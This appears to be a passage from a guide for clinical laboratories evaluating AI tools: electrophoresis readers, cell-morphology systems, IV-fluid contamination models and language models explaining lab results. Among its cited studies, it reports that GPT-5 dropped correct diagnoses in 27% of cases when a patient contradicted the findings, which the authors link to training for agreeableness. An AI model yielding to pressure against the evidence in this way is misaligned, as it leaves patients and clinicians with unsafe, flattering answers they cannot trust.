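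AIRSPE provides the best evidence that software can detect fainter spikes than people do. In its main test, reported by Biagioli and colleagues, every sample also had a more specific follow-up test as the reference standard. AIRSPE detected about 95% of the M-proteins, compared with 69% for manual reading. It also flagged 907 of the 6,963 samples without an M-protein, compared with 242 for manual reading. The system therefore found roughly 800 more M-proteins but raised 665 more false alarms, which seems a worthwhile trade-off.

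The results would look different in routine work. About 30% of the test samples had an M-protein, because doctors and laboratories order the follow-up test when they already suspect one. If only 50 of 1,000 routine samples had one, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the system would find 13 more M-proteins than people do and raise about 90 more false alarms, or about seven for each additional finding. Each false alarm leads to a follow-up test. A laboratory might still accept this, but it should repeat the calculation with its own share of positives before buying the system.

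*Artificial intelligence aided serum protein electrophoresis analysis of Finnish patient samples* (2025) used the first sample from each of 34,625 patients at Helsinki University Hospital. The researchers followed a published French method called SPECTR and trained three networks. One divides the curve into its regions, one sorts curves into normal, ambiguous and abnormal, and one estimates where an M-protein lies and how much there is. The sorting network reached an AUC of 97%. The researchers concluded that the networks were suitable for partial automation, with software handling the normal curves and people reading the rest.

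The ambiguous class is sensible because doubtful curves don't have to be classed as normal or abnormal. But a laboratory can't work out from an AUC how many abnormal curves would be classed as normal, which is the number that matters for this use and depends on the threshold. Biagioli and colleagues also note that only some of the patients had the follow-up test, so a faint M-protein that nobody looked for could count as a correct "normal". The estimated amounts had a typical error of 1.37 g/L, which matters little for a spike of 30 g/L but would make the tool a poor way to follow one of 2 g/L.

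### Immunofixation

The follow-up test is immunofixation electrophoresis. The laboratory runs the same serum in several parallel lanes and treats each lane with a reagent that holds one kind of antibody component in place. If a sharp band appears in the lane for IgG and at the same height in the lane for kappa light chains, the M-protein is IgG kappa. The result is an image with a few bands in fixed lanes, which is easier for a network to interpret than a bump on a curve.

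*Machine Learning for the Interpretation of Serum Protein and Immunofixation Electrophoresis* (Mohd Murshid, Ahmad Azman and Nasuruddin, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, five of them on immunofixation. The highest accuracy among them was 99.82%, for a system that combined three networks to recognise eight basic patterns. Its developers used 12,703 images labelled by experts. Accuracy was so high mainly because any one pattern is absent from most images, so "no" is nearly always correct. Sensitivity was 93.17%, meaning the system missed about one pattern in 15. That was still better than four readers with a year of experience, and about as good as one with five years. The system also performed well when the developers trained it only on images from a new camera system and tested it on images from the old one, a kind of test that few studies in this field have tried.

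A German laboratory group tested a system that refers images to a person when it classifies them as inconclusive or its confidence is below 90%. It referred about a quarter of the 4,416 test images. Of the rest, a little over 3,100 had a clear expert reading. Among these, the system flagged no normal images as abnormal and classified one abnormal image as normal.

Those figures exclude 638 test images for which two experts could not rule out disease. The system classified 145 of these as normal with at least 90% confidence, about 6% of all the images it classified as normal. Some of those patients were surely healthy, and the experts had also used earlier findings and clinical details that the system did not receive. But a laboratory that released the system's normal readings without review would report some images as normal when its own staff could not rule out disease.

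Mohd Murshid and colleagues found no trial in which a laboratory used one of these tools on patients and measured the effect. They also found that studies rarely included external validation, which means testing a tool on samples from somewhere other than where it was developed.

### Recognising known patterns and finding new ones

Some suppliers even suggest that their software detects disease that people can't. Biagioli and colleagues separate three claims that are easily confused: that the software recognises a known abnormality better than people do, that it detects features of the signal that people don't use, and that those features matter for the patient. In their reading, the evidence supports the first claim well, the second somewhat and the third hardly at all.

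AIRSPE's faint spikes belong under the first claim, because the software made a known signal easier to find. A person may miss a spike of 0.4 g/L, but immunofixation confirms it, and doctors have known for decades what an M-protein is. No study has shown that software detects a change in the curve before the usual tests do, or that finding an M-protein earlier in this way helps the patient. Most people who have a small M-protein and no symptoms never develop myeloma, so finding more of them may mean more years of check-ups and worry that never lead to treatment.

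The third claim needs different evidence because an expert reading, the usual reference standard, can't confirm a pattern that experts don't see. A subtle difference between two groups of curves may also come from a new batch of reagent or an ageing detector. Biagioli and colleagues propose comparing three models on the same patients and outcome. The first uses routine clinical and laboratory values, the second adds the ordinary reading of the curve, and the third adds the features the software found. Only an improvement from the second model to the third would show that the software contributes something new. A supplier who advertises early detection of disease from an ordinary protein curve should be able to produce this comparison, but at present probably can't.

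### Blood cells and bone marrow

A digital microscope photographs a stained smear, finds the cells and sorts their pictures into classes. This sorting is called pre-classification because a technologist then reviews the groups on a screen, moves any misplaced cells and confirms the count. Some systems photograph a sample of cells, and others scan the whole usable area of the slide. Agreement with manual microscopy typically ranges from about 85% to 98% for the main kinds of white cell, according to a review of the field, *Molecular Pathology, Artificial Intelligence, and New Technologies in Hematologic Diagnostics* (Alnoor, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026).

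Xu and colleagues compared Mindray's MC-100i with 15 experts on 104 blood smears containing 19,174 cells. Three senior experts set the reference answers. The system classified 95.97% of the cells correctly and came second, behind one expert with 97.58%. The other experts ranged from about 85% to 95%. The study lists Mindray among its authors' affiliations.

About five in six of these cells were normal, and the system was right on 98.57% of those. On the abnormal cells it was right on 91.38% and came fifth, ahead of most of the experts. White cells mature gradually, and when a cell lay between two stages, the system tended to choose the earlier one and the experts the later one. Choosing the earlier stage means missing fewer immature cells but raising more false alarms. The stages are partly a human convention, so nobody should expect perfect scores. The 15 experts and the system did not all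 agree on any of the 75 promyelocytes.

The system also overcalled some rare cells. It recognised all 57 plasma cells in the test but seems to have given the same label to 44 other cells, because the 56.44% accuracy that Xu and colleagues report for this class matches 57 correct calls out of 101. The accuracy for reactive lymphocytes, which appear in viral infections and can resemble leukaemia cells, was 55.56%. The system judges each cell alone, whereas an expert who is unsure looks at the neighbouring cells and the rest of the smear. An unnecessary flag takes a minute of someone's time if a person reviews the flagged cells, but without that review a patient with glandular fever could get a report that suggests a much more serious disease.

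Bone marrow is harder to read because it contains more kinds of cell, most of them immature, and the smears are often thick. In *Assessment of the Performance of Siemens Scopio Digital Morphology on Bone Marrow*, Zini, Marra and colleagues (2026) ran 350 marrow samples from patients with blood cancers and related disorders through a whole-slide system at a hospital in Rome. They compared the system's cell percentages with those of haematologists at the microscope, both before and after an expert corrected its labels on screen.

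| Cells counted | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Granulocytic series | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Red cell precursors | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Blasts, samples with under 5% | 0.91 | not given separately |
| Blasts, samples with over 5% | 0.59 | 0.84 |

Blasts are the most immature cells, and a high share of them can mean acute leukaemia. Doctors commonly use 5% blasts as one of the limits for judging whether treatment has worked. So the uncorrected system, which was most reliable in near-normal marrows, was least reliable where the blast count matters most. Correlation also doesn't detect consistent proportional undercounting, so a system that counted exactly half the blasts in every sample would score a perfect 1. Zini and colleagues conclude that the system is useful with an expert in charge but should not replace one.

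Sixteen of the 350 samples produced no count because the smears were too crowded, and all sixteen came from patients with leukaemia or leukaemic lymphoma. A study or brochure that excludes such samples from its accuracy figure leaves out some of the sickest patients. The system did better than people in one respect, which was finding megakaryocytes, the large cells that make platelets. In 32 samples where the microscope report listed these cells as apparently absent, the system found between one and seven. Searching a whole slide for a few large cells is tedious, which may explain why people missed them.

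### Combined values: fluid from a drip in the blood tube

When intravenous fluid gets into a blood sample, the analyser measures the sample correctly but the result misdescribes the patient. The effect on a chemistry panel follows from mixing:

measured value = (1 − f) × value in blood + f × value in fluid

Here f is the share of the sample that is contaminating fluid. Suppose a fifth of the sample is saline, which contains 154 mmol/L of chloride and no potassium. A potassium of 4.0 mmol/L falls to 3.2, and a chloride of 100 rises to about 111. Together, these changes suggest saline contamination. Developers can use this formula to make any number of contaminated results from clean ones, which helps because real examples with a confirmed cause are scarce.

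A group at Washington University in St. Louis used simulated contamination in this way for chemistry panels. Their software mapped the panels so that similar ones lay close together, then flagged real panels that fell in the same area as the simulated ones. CLN's *The Sample* reports that reviewers agreed with 78 of 100 consecutive alerts, and that the routine workflow had missed 58 of the cases. The tool raised only about three alerts per 1,000 results. *Prospective and external validation of an ensemble learning approach*, which describes a successor, reports that the original tool missed milder contamination that was still large enough to matter.

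Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recount that researchers in the same group also gave simulated cases to GPT-4, a general language model, and that trained health professionals did better. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current language models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence of how one of them would perform. It is still a reason why a laboratory should test a general model on this specific task before relying on it.

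Contamination is harder to detect in blood counts. The fluid adds extra chloride to a sample but no blood cells, so it only lowers the counts. If fluid fills a fifth of the tube, a haemoglobin of 120 g/L becomes 96, and platelets and white cells drop by the same proportion. Bleeding followed by a large infusion can produce much the same results. The next sample reveals the contamination, because the values return to their earlier levels with no treatment to explain the change.

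Two models from Washington University and the University of Utah, reported in 2026, rely on that rebound, comparing haemoglobin, platelets and white cells across three consecutive counts. HCPLive's *Uncovering Hidden IV Fluid Contamination Through Machine Learning, With Carly Maucione, MD* (2026) gives AUCs of 0.972 and 0.957. The models marked about 2% of hospital blood counts as possibly contaminated. Because a falsely low haemoglobin can lead a doctor to order blood, the researchers also judged that 6–9% of the transfusions they could assess may have been unnecessary.

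The models look less ready when judged by the area under the precision-recall curve than by their high AUCs. This area is roughly the average share of alerts that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and it was 0.723 for one model and 0.619 for the other. The two measures differ because contamination is uncommon, and they differ for the same reason in tools that look for the wrong patient's blood in a tube.

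The models also miss contaminated samples. According to AABB's *Machine Learning May Help Spot Contaminated Blood Counts* (2025), expert reviewers found contamination in 5.3% of counts at Utah and 3.7% at Washington University, about twice what the model flagged. A model that needs the next sample also can't stop the current result from being released, and the patient may already have had a transfusion by the time the next count arrives.

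Carly Maucione, the physician who presented the work, does not consider the tool ready for routine use. In HCPLive's *Blending Education, Machine Learning to Detect IV Fluid Contaminated CBCs*, she says that no definitive test for contamination exists, so the models can only be compared with expert opinion, and that more of the alerts would have to be correct before anyone delayed a transfusion because of one. HCPLive's *Can AI Fix This Hidden Hospital Error?* (2026) repeated in October that the tool wasn't ready. For now, she puts more hope in teaching nurses, doctors and laboratory staff to recognise the pattern and repeat a suspicious count. A hospital could already use the models to find which wards contaminate the most samples, and train the staff there. That use needs no real-time answer, and a false alarm does little harm.

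### Faint lines on rapid tests

A rapid test for an infection shows a control line and, if it is positive, a test line, which can be so faint that two people disagree about whether it is there. A phone app can photograph the strip, correct for the lighting and compare the colour where the test line should be with the colour around it. This produces a short curve with one or two spikes, and a faint line, like a small M-protein, appears as a small spike that is hard to tell from the background. Nearly everyone reads a strong line correctly, so an app can have high overall accuracy and still misread faint lines. A clinic needs the results for faint lines alone, from ordinary users in ordinary light, on the brand of test that it stocks. The app should also enforce the reading time, because some strips develop a faint mark as they dry.

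### What to ask a supplier

A supplier should be able to say where the training samples came from, how many patients, not just images, they represent, and who or what decided the correct answers. If experts supplied the labels, the tool has learned to reproduce their judgments, including their mistakes. If the labels came from a more definitive test, the samples probably came from patients already suspected of having the disease. Laboratories would also benefit from asking to see a few training images exactly as the model received them. Anyone who had looked at the protein curves in the Korean data would have noticed the hand-drawn marks.

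The answer about instruments should name models, reagents or stains, and software versions, rather than claim that the tool "works with all major analysers". In Helsinki, the researchers trained the networks on samples from their own hospital before testing the networks, so the good result supports the method but does not show that a finished product would work in a new hospital without retraining. If a tool needs local training, the laboratory should find out who does it, how many samples it takes and who tests the retrained version.

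The laboratory should ask for the counts behind any percentages reported for rare classes. A claim of "100% sensitivity for plasma cells" is weak evidence if it rests on 57 cells from four patients. Even if those cells were independent, a tool that finds only 95% of plasma cells would have about a one in 20 chance of finding all 57. The supplier should also provide a table showing which classes the tool mistook for which others, because calling a blast a lymphocyte is more serious than confusing two neighbouring stages of a maturing cell, which is usually harmless.

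A tool's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is the hardest thing to learn from a brochure. Class probabilities always add up to 1, so a model with ten classes will divide the full probability among them even if the sample belongs to none. Some tools can decline to classify a sample. The marrow system in Rome put many lymphoma cells into an "unclassified" group and gave no count for smears it could not handle, which is much better than a confident guess. Drugs can also interfere with a reading. Daratumumab, a treatment for myeloma, is itself an antibody and can produce its own spike on the curve. Biagioli and colleagues advise that a tool should prompt a confirmatory test when it flags a possible drug spike, and they advise against subtracting the drug's presumed share from the reported M-protein.

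The laboratory can test some of this during a demonstration by bringing its own difficult samples: a patient on daratumumab, a small IgA M-protein in the beta region, an overcrowded smear, a curve from the wrong type of specimen. Twenty samples are enough to show whether the tool ever withholds an answer, but too few to give a reliable error rate. If it classifies all of them with high confidence, the confidence threshold offers little protection, and a person should keep reading every sample.

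## Deciding whether a language model should interpret the report

Unlike the tools in the previous section, a single language model can explain a word, suggest a diagnosis and describe a photograph. Approving a language model for the laboratory therefore means little until someone has decided which questions it will answer and for whom.

### Four uses with different risks

Suppose the 68-year-old man with back pain opens his report at home, finds a small spike in the gamma region of his protein curve, and asks a chatbot what the gamma region is. A slightly wrong answer does little harm. But he will probably ask next whether he has cancer, and the chatbot will answer that too. Explaining terms is the safest use only if the chatbot does nothing more, because nobody with medical training reads its answers before he does.

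The model could instead draft a comment on the result for a specialist to correct and sign. An error in a draft reaches the patient only if the reviewer misses it. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* describes a pilot of a similar approach at Stanford Health Care from January to March 2025, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted comments on laboratory, imaging and pathology results for clinicians.

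A model can also advise the clinician who ordered the test. The clinician knows the patient and can reject bad advice, but often asks because the result lies outside their field, and may base treatment on the answer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a system of this kind in African primary care. Reviewers found false content in 50 of the system's 1,469 responses (3.4%). One response expanded "FGC" in a clinical note as "female genital circumcision" when it meant "fair general condition", an error any clinician would notice. A busy clinician could easily accept another response, which treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where the usual limit doesn't apply because the city is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

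Some language models also read images, such as photographs of blood cells. The model then produces the finding as well as the explanation. If it mistakes a blast for a lymphocyte, its explanation may be sensible but describe the wrong type of cell.

### Why the same values get different answers

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. The answer also depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including the question, the results and any instructions. Two people with identical results can therefore get different interpretations, and so can one person who asks twice.

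In *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025) measured how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the reference intervals of common tests in a 30-year-old of 170 cm and 70 kg, sending 726,000 requests over five days. For a typical test, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) was about 16% for the upper limit and 27% for the lower limit. If the average upper limit for creatinine were 100 µmol/L, a 16% variation would put many answers anywhere from 84 to 116, so a man with a creatinine of 108 would be told it was high in some chats and normal in others.

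The true variation was probably larger. Meyer and colleagues could analyse only 246,842 of the answers, mainly because the models kept changing the unit or its spelling for 75 tests. In one of the odder mistakes, a model multiplied the target range for the drug cyclosporin, 50–200 ng/mL, by the patient's weight and got 3,500–14,000.

At the upper limit of the reference interval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers varied nearly four times as much as GPT-4o's. All three models tested are now old, and a current one may well give the same interval every time. That interval could still be wrong, because the right one depends on the laboratory's method and patients. Including the laboratory's interval in the prompt, next to the result and its unit, solves this problem, but patients who copy numbers into a chatbot often leave the interval out.

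Adding information can also make an answer worse. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven models clinical cases in two versions, one clean and one with the kind of remarks real patients make. In one case, the liver results pointed clearly to alcohol damage. GPT-5 recognised this in the clean version but dropped the diagnosis when the patient firmly denied drinking. Across 40 cases in which the patient contradicted the findings, GPT-5 reversed nine of its initially correct judgements, or 27%. The figure was 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for a DeepSeek model.

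Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable caused this. That is plausible, but their test can't separate the effect of that training from other differences between the models. They also compared a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a version given extra training on medical texts. The medical version reversed half of its correct judgements, compared with 27% for the original. So a supplier's description of a model as "medically trained" is no evidence that it is safer.

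### Blood counts from real patients

*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test on real laboratory reports. It used the blood counts of 100 patients with blood diseases at a university hospital in Hangzhou, China. Each model received the full count with its reference intervals and the analyser's alerts, plus the patient's complaint, the examination findings and the doctor's first suspected diagnosis. The models had to explain the alerts, list the abnormal values, relate them to each other, suggest diagnoses and advise on next steps. They answered in Chinese, in at most 500 words and without disclaimers. Four laboratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

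The researchers also repeated the diagnosis task with the doctor's suspicion removed from the prompt. The table gives the number of cases out of 100. "DeepSeek R1" in the table refers to DeepSeek-R1-0528.

| The model's first-choice diagnosis | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the final diagnosis, suspicion included | 93 | 92 | 89 |
| Matched the final diagnosis, suspicion left out | 79 | 77 | 72 |
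| Matched the doctor's suspicion, suspicion included | 91 | 80 | 96 |

These counts also imply that the doctors' first suspicion was right in 85 to 88 cases, if a match meant the same thing in every comparison. Grok 4 matched the suspicion in 96 cases and the final diagnosis in 89, so the suspicion and the diagnosis must have agreed in at least 85. DeepSeek R1 matched the final diagnosis in 92 cases but the suspicion in only 80, so the suspicion must have been wrong in at least 12. The models did slightly better than the doctors when the prompt included the suspicion, and clearly worse when it didn't. These results are reasonable support for using a model as a second opinion, but weak support for letting it interpret a blood count that no doctor has considered.

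Even the lower figures may overstate how well the models perform. The researchers started with 449 patients, excluded those with normal or only subtly abnormal blood counts, and drew the 100 from the 220 whose counts showed a characteristic abnormal pattern. Nobody in the test was healthy, so it didn't measure how often these models would find a disease in someone who has none. That error matters most when patients use the models at home.

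Ye and colleagues sorted the mistakes into hallucinations (made-up facts) and reasoning errors (conclusions that the evidence doesn't support). GPT-5 produced 12 hallucinations when explaining the analyser's alerts. For example, it advised staff to correct the white cell count by hand, which modern analysers do automatically. DeepSeek R1 misread a reference limit once. Grok 4 had no hallucinations in these two tasks but made nine reasoning errors when advising on next steps, mostly by giving generic advice that ignored the patient's values. All three models sometimes concluded too much about a disease from a single result.

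The researchers propose letting models list abnormal values automatically while experts review the alerts, diagnoses and advice. Expert review is sensible, but laboratories don't need a model to list abnormal values. The laboratory information system already marks values outside their intervals, using a fixed comparison that avoids a model's occasional errors in reading a limit.

### Retrieval from the laboratory's own documents

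GPT-5 made its mistake about the white cell count because it lacked information about the instrument that the analyser's manual would have provided. Retrieval-augmented generation can supply the model with such documents. The laboratory collects its approved material, such as the test directory, procedures and lists of substances that interfere with each test, and software divides it into short passages. For each question, the software searches for the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them. The laboratory can then correct an answer by correcting a document, without changing the model.

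Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe Laboratory-AI, a system that found relevant factors and normal ranges better with retrieval than without it. They also report a test of five models on 120 real urine reports from patients with kidney disease. The models were still weak on information specific to the analyser, which is the sort of gap retrieval ought to fill.

Letting a language model search the laboratory's documents helps only if the documents are correct. If a laboratory changes its creatinine method in March and leaves the old test directory in the collection, the model will quote the old interval, and the answer will look more trustworthy because it names an official source. The search can also return the wrong passage, such as the adult interval for a child. Reference intervals don't require a search, because the laboratory information system holds the correct interval for each result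 and can insert it directly.

Retrieval is much less effective against reasoning errors, because a model can receive the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Retrieval also cannot supply facts that laboratory documents don't contain, such as that the patient started a new drug last week.

### Textbook cases and questions about cause

Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested three newer models, ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on all 100 cases from a textbook for medical students and junior doctors. Thirty-two cases concerned chemistry, immunology or genetics, and the rest concerned tissue, blood diseases and microbiology. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

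| | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis fully correct | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Clearly unsafe advice, or advice against guidelines | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 96% | 95% | 94% |

These are good results, but the models may do better on these cases than on new patients. The book was published, so its cases or discussions of them could have been in the training data. Textbook cases also contain the information needed to solve them and little else. Exam results in brochures need careful reading, since every model did better when the right answer was one of four options than when it had to produce a diagnosis.

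The safety figures are too imprecise to rank the models. With 100 cases, an observed rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%. Ulutaş and Pekmezci also asked each question only once, so the scores don't show whether the same model would give the same advice again.

None of these studies covers a model released in late 2026, because publication lags behind model releases. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5 three days after it came out in August 2025, but their results did not appear until June 2026. A laboratory will therefore seldom find a published test of the version a supplier is offering. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes described above, but the laboratory will have to check this itself.

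Giving advice often requires reasoning about cause and effect as well as recognising patterns. In *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues (2025) wrote 99 questions about eight common blood tests. A third were about association, such as whether smoking goes along with a higher HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Another third were about intervention, such as what would happen to a patient's HbA1c if she stopped smoking. The rest were counterfactual, such as whether her HbA1c would be the same now if she had never smoked. Four medically trained raters judged the answers of two models, named in the paper as GPT-o1 and Llama-3.2-8b-instruct.

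GPT-o1 did better, with an overall AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.73. The other numbers need care because the abstract doesn't match the results. The abstract gives specificities of 0.93 and 0.80, but the results table gives 0.70 and 0.62. The abstract also states that both models did worst on the counterfactual questions, but most raters accepted only 45 of the 66 association answers, compared with 54 of the 66 counterfactual answers and 60 of the 66 intervention answers.

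The study is weak evidence about which kind of question is difficult for a model. It is more useful as an example of how hard such answers are to mark. The raters split two against two on thirteen of the association answers. Nobody can look up what one woman's HbA1c would have been if she had never smoked, so a laboratory that lets a model answer such questions will have trouble telling when the model is wrong.

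### Photographs of cells, urine and parasites

In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe tests they ran between October and December 2024 on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Perplexity Pro, which also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each system had to name the object marked by an arrow in 177 images from a Taiwanese programme that checks how well laboratories identify what they see.

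Gemini did best, with a reported overall accuracy of 78.5% when the prompt asked what the image showed and gave no examples. It named 92.0% of the urine images correctly, 75.5% of the parasites and 64.1% of the blood cells. Those figures work out to 133 of the 177 images, or 75%, so the reported total looks a little high. Three of the models got only 18–28% of the blood cells right. Licensed technologists scored close to 100% on the same images.

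The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. Gemini's accuracy was only 67.2% when the prompt asked it to choose from 20 possible answers, even though these came from the programme's own answer categories. Asking the better models to describe the cell before naming it raised their accuracy on blood smears by another 8–12%. Asking the model to reconsider its answer helped with urine but hardly at all with blood or parasites.

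All five models are about two years old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The effect of prompt wording is more likely to last, so a laboratory that tests one prompt and then lets staff write their own has not tested the prompts they will use. The dedicated cell reader in the previous section did much better than these general models, although on different images. A laboratory would need a good reason to prefer a general language model for routine blood smears.

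### A study that found no errors

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Interpretation of Clinical Chemistry*, D'Urso, Paladini and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 reports from three Italian laboratories that used different instruments. Three experienced laboratory physicians reviewed the explanations and found them 100% accurate, with no hallucinations. Of 70 people who received such explanations, 90% rated them positively.

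The task was narrower than in the other studies. The chatbot had to explain the values without making a diagnosis, and it saw only the report, including any age and sex printed on it. Each value came with its reference interval, so the model didn't have to supply one from memory. In a preliminary comparison on 25 reports, Claude scored 100%, GPT-4 93.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 91.5%. Narrowing the task and supplying the intervals plausibly removes many errors.

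The published examples make the perfect score harder to accept. In two of them, the reports for a 65-year-old man and a 30-year-old man share many identical values, including a low glucose of 55 mg/dL and an HbA1c of 8.2%, which suggests diabetes. The chatbot called for urgent medical intervention for the older man because of the low glucose, but wrote that none of the younger man's values was immediately dangerous. At least one of these answers should have lost marks. The younger man's report also contains two different white cell counts, 7.2 and 14.91, which makes it doubtful that it is an unaltered report on one sample.

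The answers used for comparison also had problems. The researchers list "mild anemia" among the key findings for an eight-year-old girl whose haemoglobin was 13.2 g/dL, well within the printed interval of 11.5–15.5. The chatbot described her blood as healthy, which seems the better interpretation.

Even if the marking was flawless, finding no errors in 100 reports is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a laboratory that sends out 10,000 explanations a month would send about 300 wrong ones. Patient ratings wouldn't reveal these errors, because someone who needs an explanation can't tell that it is wrong. About 7% of the participants said they might rely on the chatbot next time without seeing a doctor. D'Urso and colleagues doubt that perfect accuracy would last in routine use.

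### Services that patients can already use

Laboratories have begun using language models to explain results to patients before better studies are available. Quest Diagnostics (2026), one of the largest US laboratory companies, launched Quest AI Companion in March 2026 for adult users of its patient portal. The service uses Google's Gemini models to explain terms and results, describe trends and help patients write questions for their doctor. The company advertises an analysis of up to five years of results that can uncover possible health risks.

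According to Quest Diagnostics' *Want a clearer understanding of your lab results*, the company's chatbot can access the patient's age, sex and at most 20 completed results from a five-year period, but not medications, diagnoses or procedures. For someone who has a test every month, 20 results go back less than two years. The company says it has tested the information the chatbot provides but gives no error rate. It tells users not to use the chatbot for diagnosis, and not to start, stop or change a treatment because of it unless their healthcare provider advises them to.

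Labcorp (2026), a competitor, followed in May with MyLabcorp, an app that uses OpenAI's models. MLO's *Labcorp unveils MyLabcorp app for personalized patient-centered lab result reporting* describes a chat assistant that explains results and discusses "lifestyle considerations" based on the patient's Labcorp tests. In a footnote, the company says the app gives no diagnoses or treatment recommendations. Fierce Biotech's *Labcorp joins lab results personalization push with 'MyLabcorp' AI app* (2026) contains no accuracy figures, but it reports that 41% of consumers in a survey Labcorp ran alongside the launch said they used AI to interpret laboratory results. Labcorp correctly warns that many AI tools lack clinical context, but its own app, which works from Labcorp's test data, has only part of that context.

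The Polish company Labplus has a system that goes further, asking patients questions and then recommending a next step, from an appointment with a family doctor to an urgent referral. Rzeczpospolita's *Labplus automatyzuje diagnostykę. AI zinterpretuje wyniki 3 mln badań Polaków* describes the system as a combination of checked medical knowledge and machine learning, so it may not use a language model. It has been a certified medical device in Europe since 2022, and agreements with large laboratory chains could bring it to three million tests a month. The newspaper mentions a clinical study at the Medical University of Silesia but gives no results, and it reports no warning to users like those the two American companies give.

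The company's numbers are hard to reconcile. Its chief executive says that of the 250,000 Poles who receive results each day, 7,000 (2.8%) put their lives at risk by not getting immediate help. The system has interpreted over two million tests and detected a threat to life or health in about 3,500 patients. The two rates agree only if each patient had about 16 tests. Otherwise, either the system misses many of these patients or there are fewer of them than the company says. It is also unclear how many of the 3,500 alarms were correct.

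### Understanding, reassurance and alarm

The best argument for these services is that patients look for an explanation anyway. US law requires immediate release of results, so many people read theirs before a doctor has commented. *Aplicaciones y retos de ChatGPT en la medicina de laboratorio*, a Spanish-language review, cites a study in which 46% of patients searched the internet to interpret their results. A chatbot inside the laboratory's portal at least receives the right numbers, units and reference intervals without anyone copying them by hand.

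Explanations may also lead people to act sooner. The same review cites a study in which 71% of patients who received automatic explanations kept up with follow-up care, compared with 49% of those who received only results. This is the most encouraging figure for patients, but automatic explanations don't have to come from a language model. A fixed text such as "please see your doctor within a week" might have had the same effect.

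The risks come mainly from information the chatbot lacks. For example, a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, may have a clotting test result (INR) of 2.5. That would be high in a healthy person, but it is usually what the doctor is aiming for in someone on this drug. A chatbot without access to the medication list may describe the result as abnormal, and a worried patient may skip a dose. The small print includes advice not to change treatment, but it doesn't mention that this INR is usually on target for someone taking warfarin.

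Correct explanations can also alarm people. A long panel often flags at least one result in a healthy person, so a chatbot that lists the possible causes of each flagged result will frighten many people who have nothing wrong with them, and some will ask for more tests.

False reassurance is rarer but worse. The man with back pain might read that a small spike in the gamma region is common at his age and usually harmless. That is true for most people with a small M-protein and no symptoms, but he has symptoms, and the chatbot will take them into account only if he thinks to mention them. In The Guardian's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn also says that users may not supply all the context an answer needs.

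In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged 888 chatbot answers to short questions of the kind that patients type into a search engine. They considered 5% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama. The questions were about general health rather than laboratory reports, and the models date from 2024. One fault the physicians looked for was failing to ask the patient a necessary question. A portal chatbot could reduce this fault by asking about symptoms and medicines before it interprets anything, as Labplus does.

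### Where a laboratory could start

A laboratory may not need a language model for common patterns. A specialist can write a comment once, for example that a high potassium with a low calcium may come from the wrong tube, and the laboratory information system can attach it by rule, so that every patient with that pattern gets the same checked text. D'Urso and colleagues note that 96% of Italian laboratories add comments to reports but that most have no standard procedure for writing them. Specialists who disagree about what a comment should say will also disagree about whether a model's version is right, so they should agree on the content of comments before considering a model.

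A language model is more useful when the combination of results is unusual, or when a correct comment needs rewording for a patient. It is best to start by having the model draft comments for a specialist to correct. The specialist would have written these comments anyway, and each correction shows what kind of mistake the model makes on the laboratory's own reports. If correcting the drafts takes longer than writing from scratch, the laboratory can stop without having harmed anyone.

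A chatbot for patients is harder to justify at present, because no one reviews its answers and the companies that offer one have published little about its errors. A laboratory that still wants one could limit it to explaining what a test measures and how the patient's value compares with the printed interval. It could also keep the chatbot from discussing results that need urgent treatment or suggest cancer, such as the spike in the man's protein curve, until a clinician has spoken to the patient.

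## Validating the tool before results depend on it

A supplier's figures can show that a tool is worth testing, but not how it will perform on a particular laboratory's instruments and patients. For example, *Prospective and external validation of an ensemble learning approach* reports two tests of a model that detects drip fluid in blood samples. Between the developers' own data and an external set, sensitivity rose from 86% to 100% and specificity fell from 99.3% to 98.0%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a tool's calls match the truth perfectly, fell from 0.747 to 0.387. These figures imply that about two thirds of the alerts were correct in the first set but only about 15% in the second, because the false-alarm rate nearly tripled and contamination was rarer.

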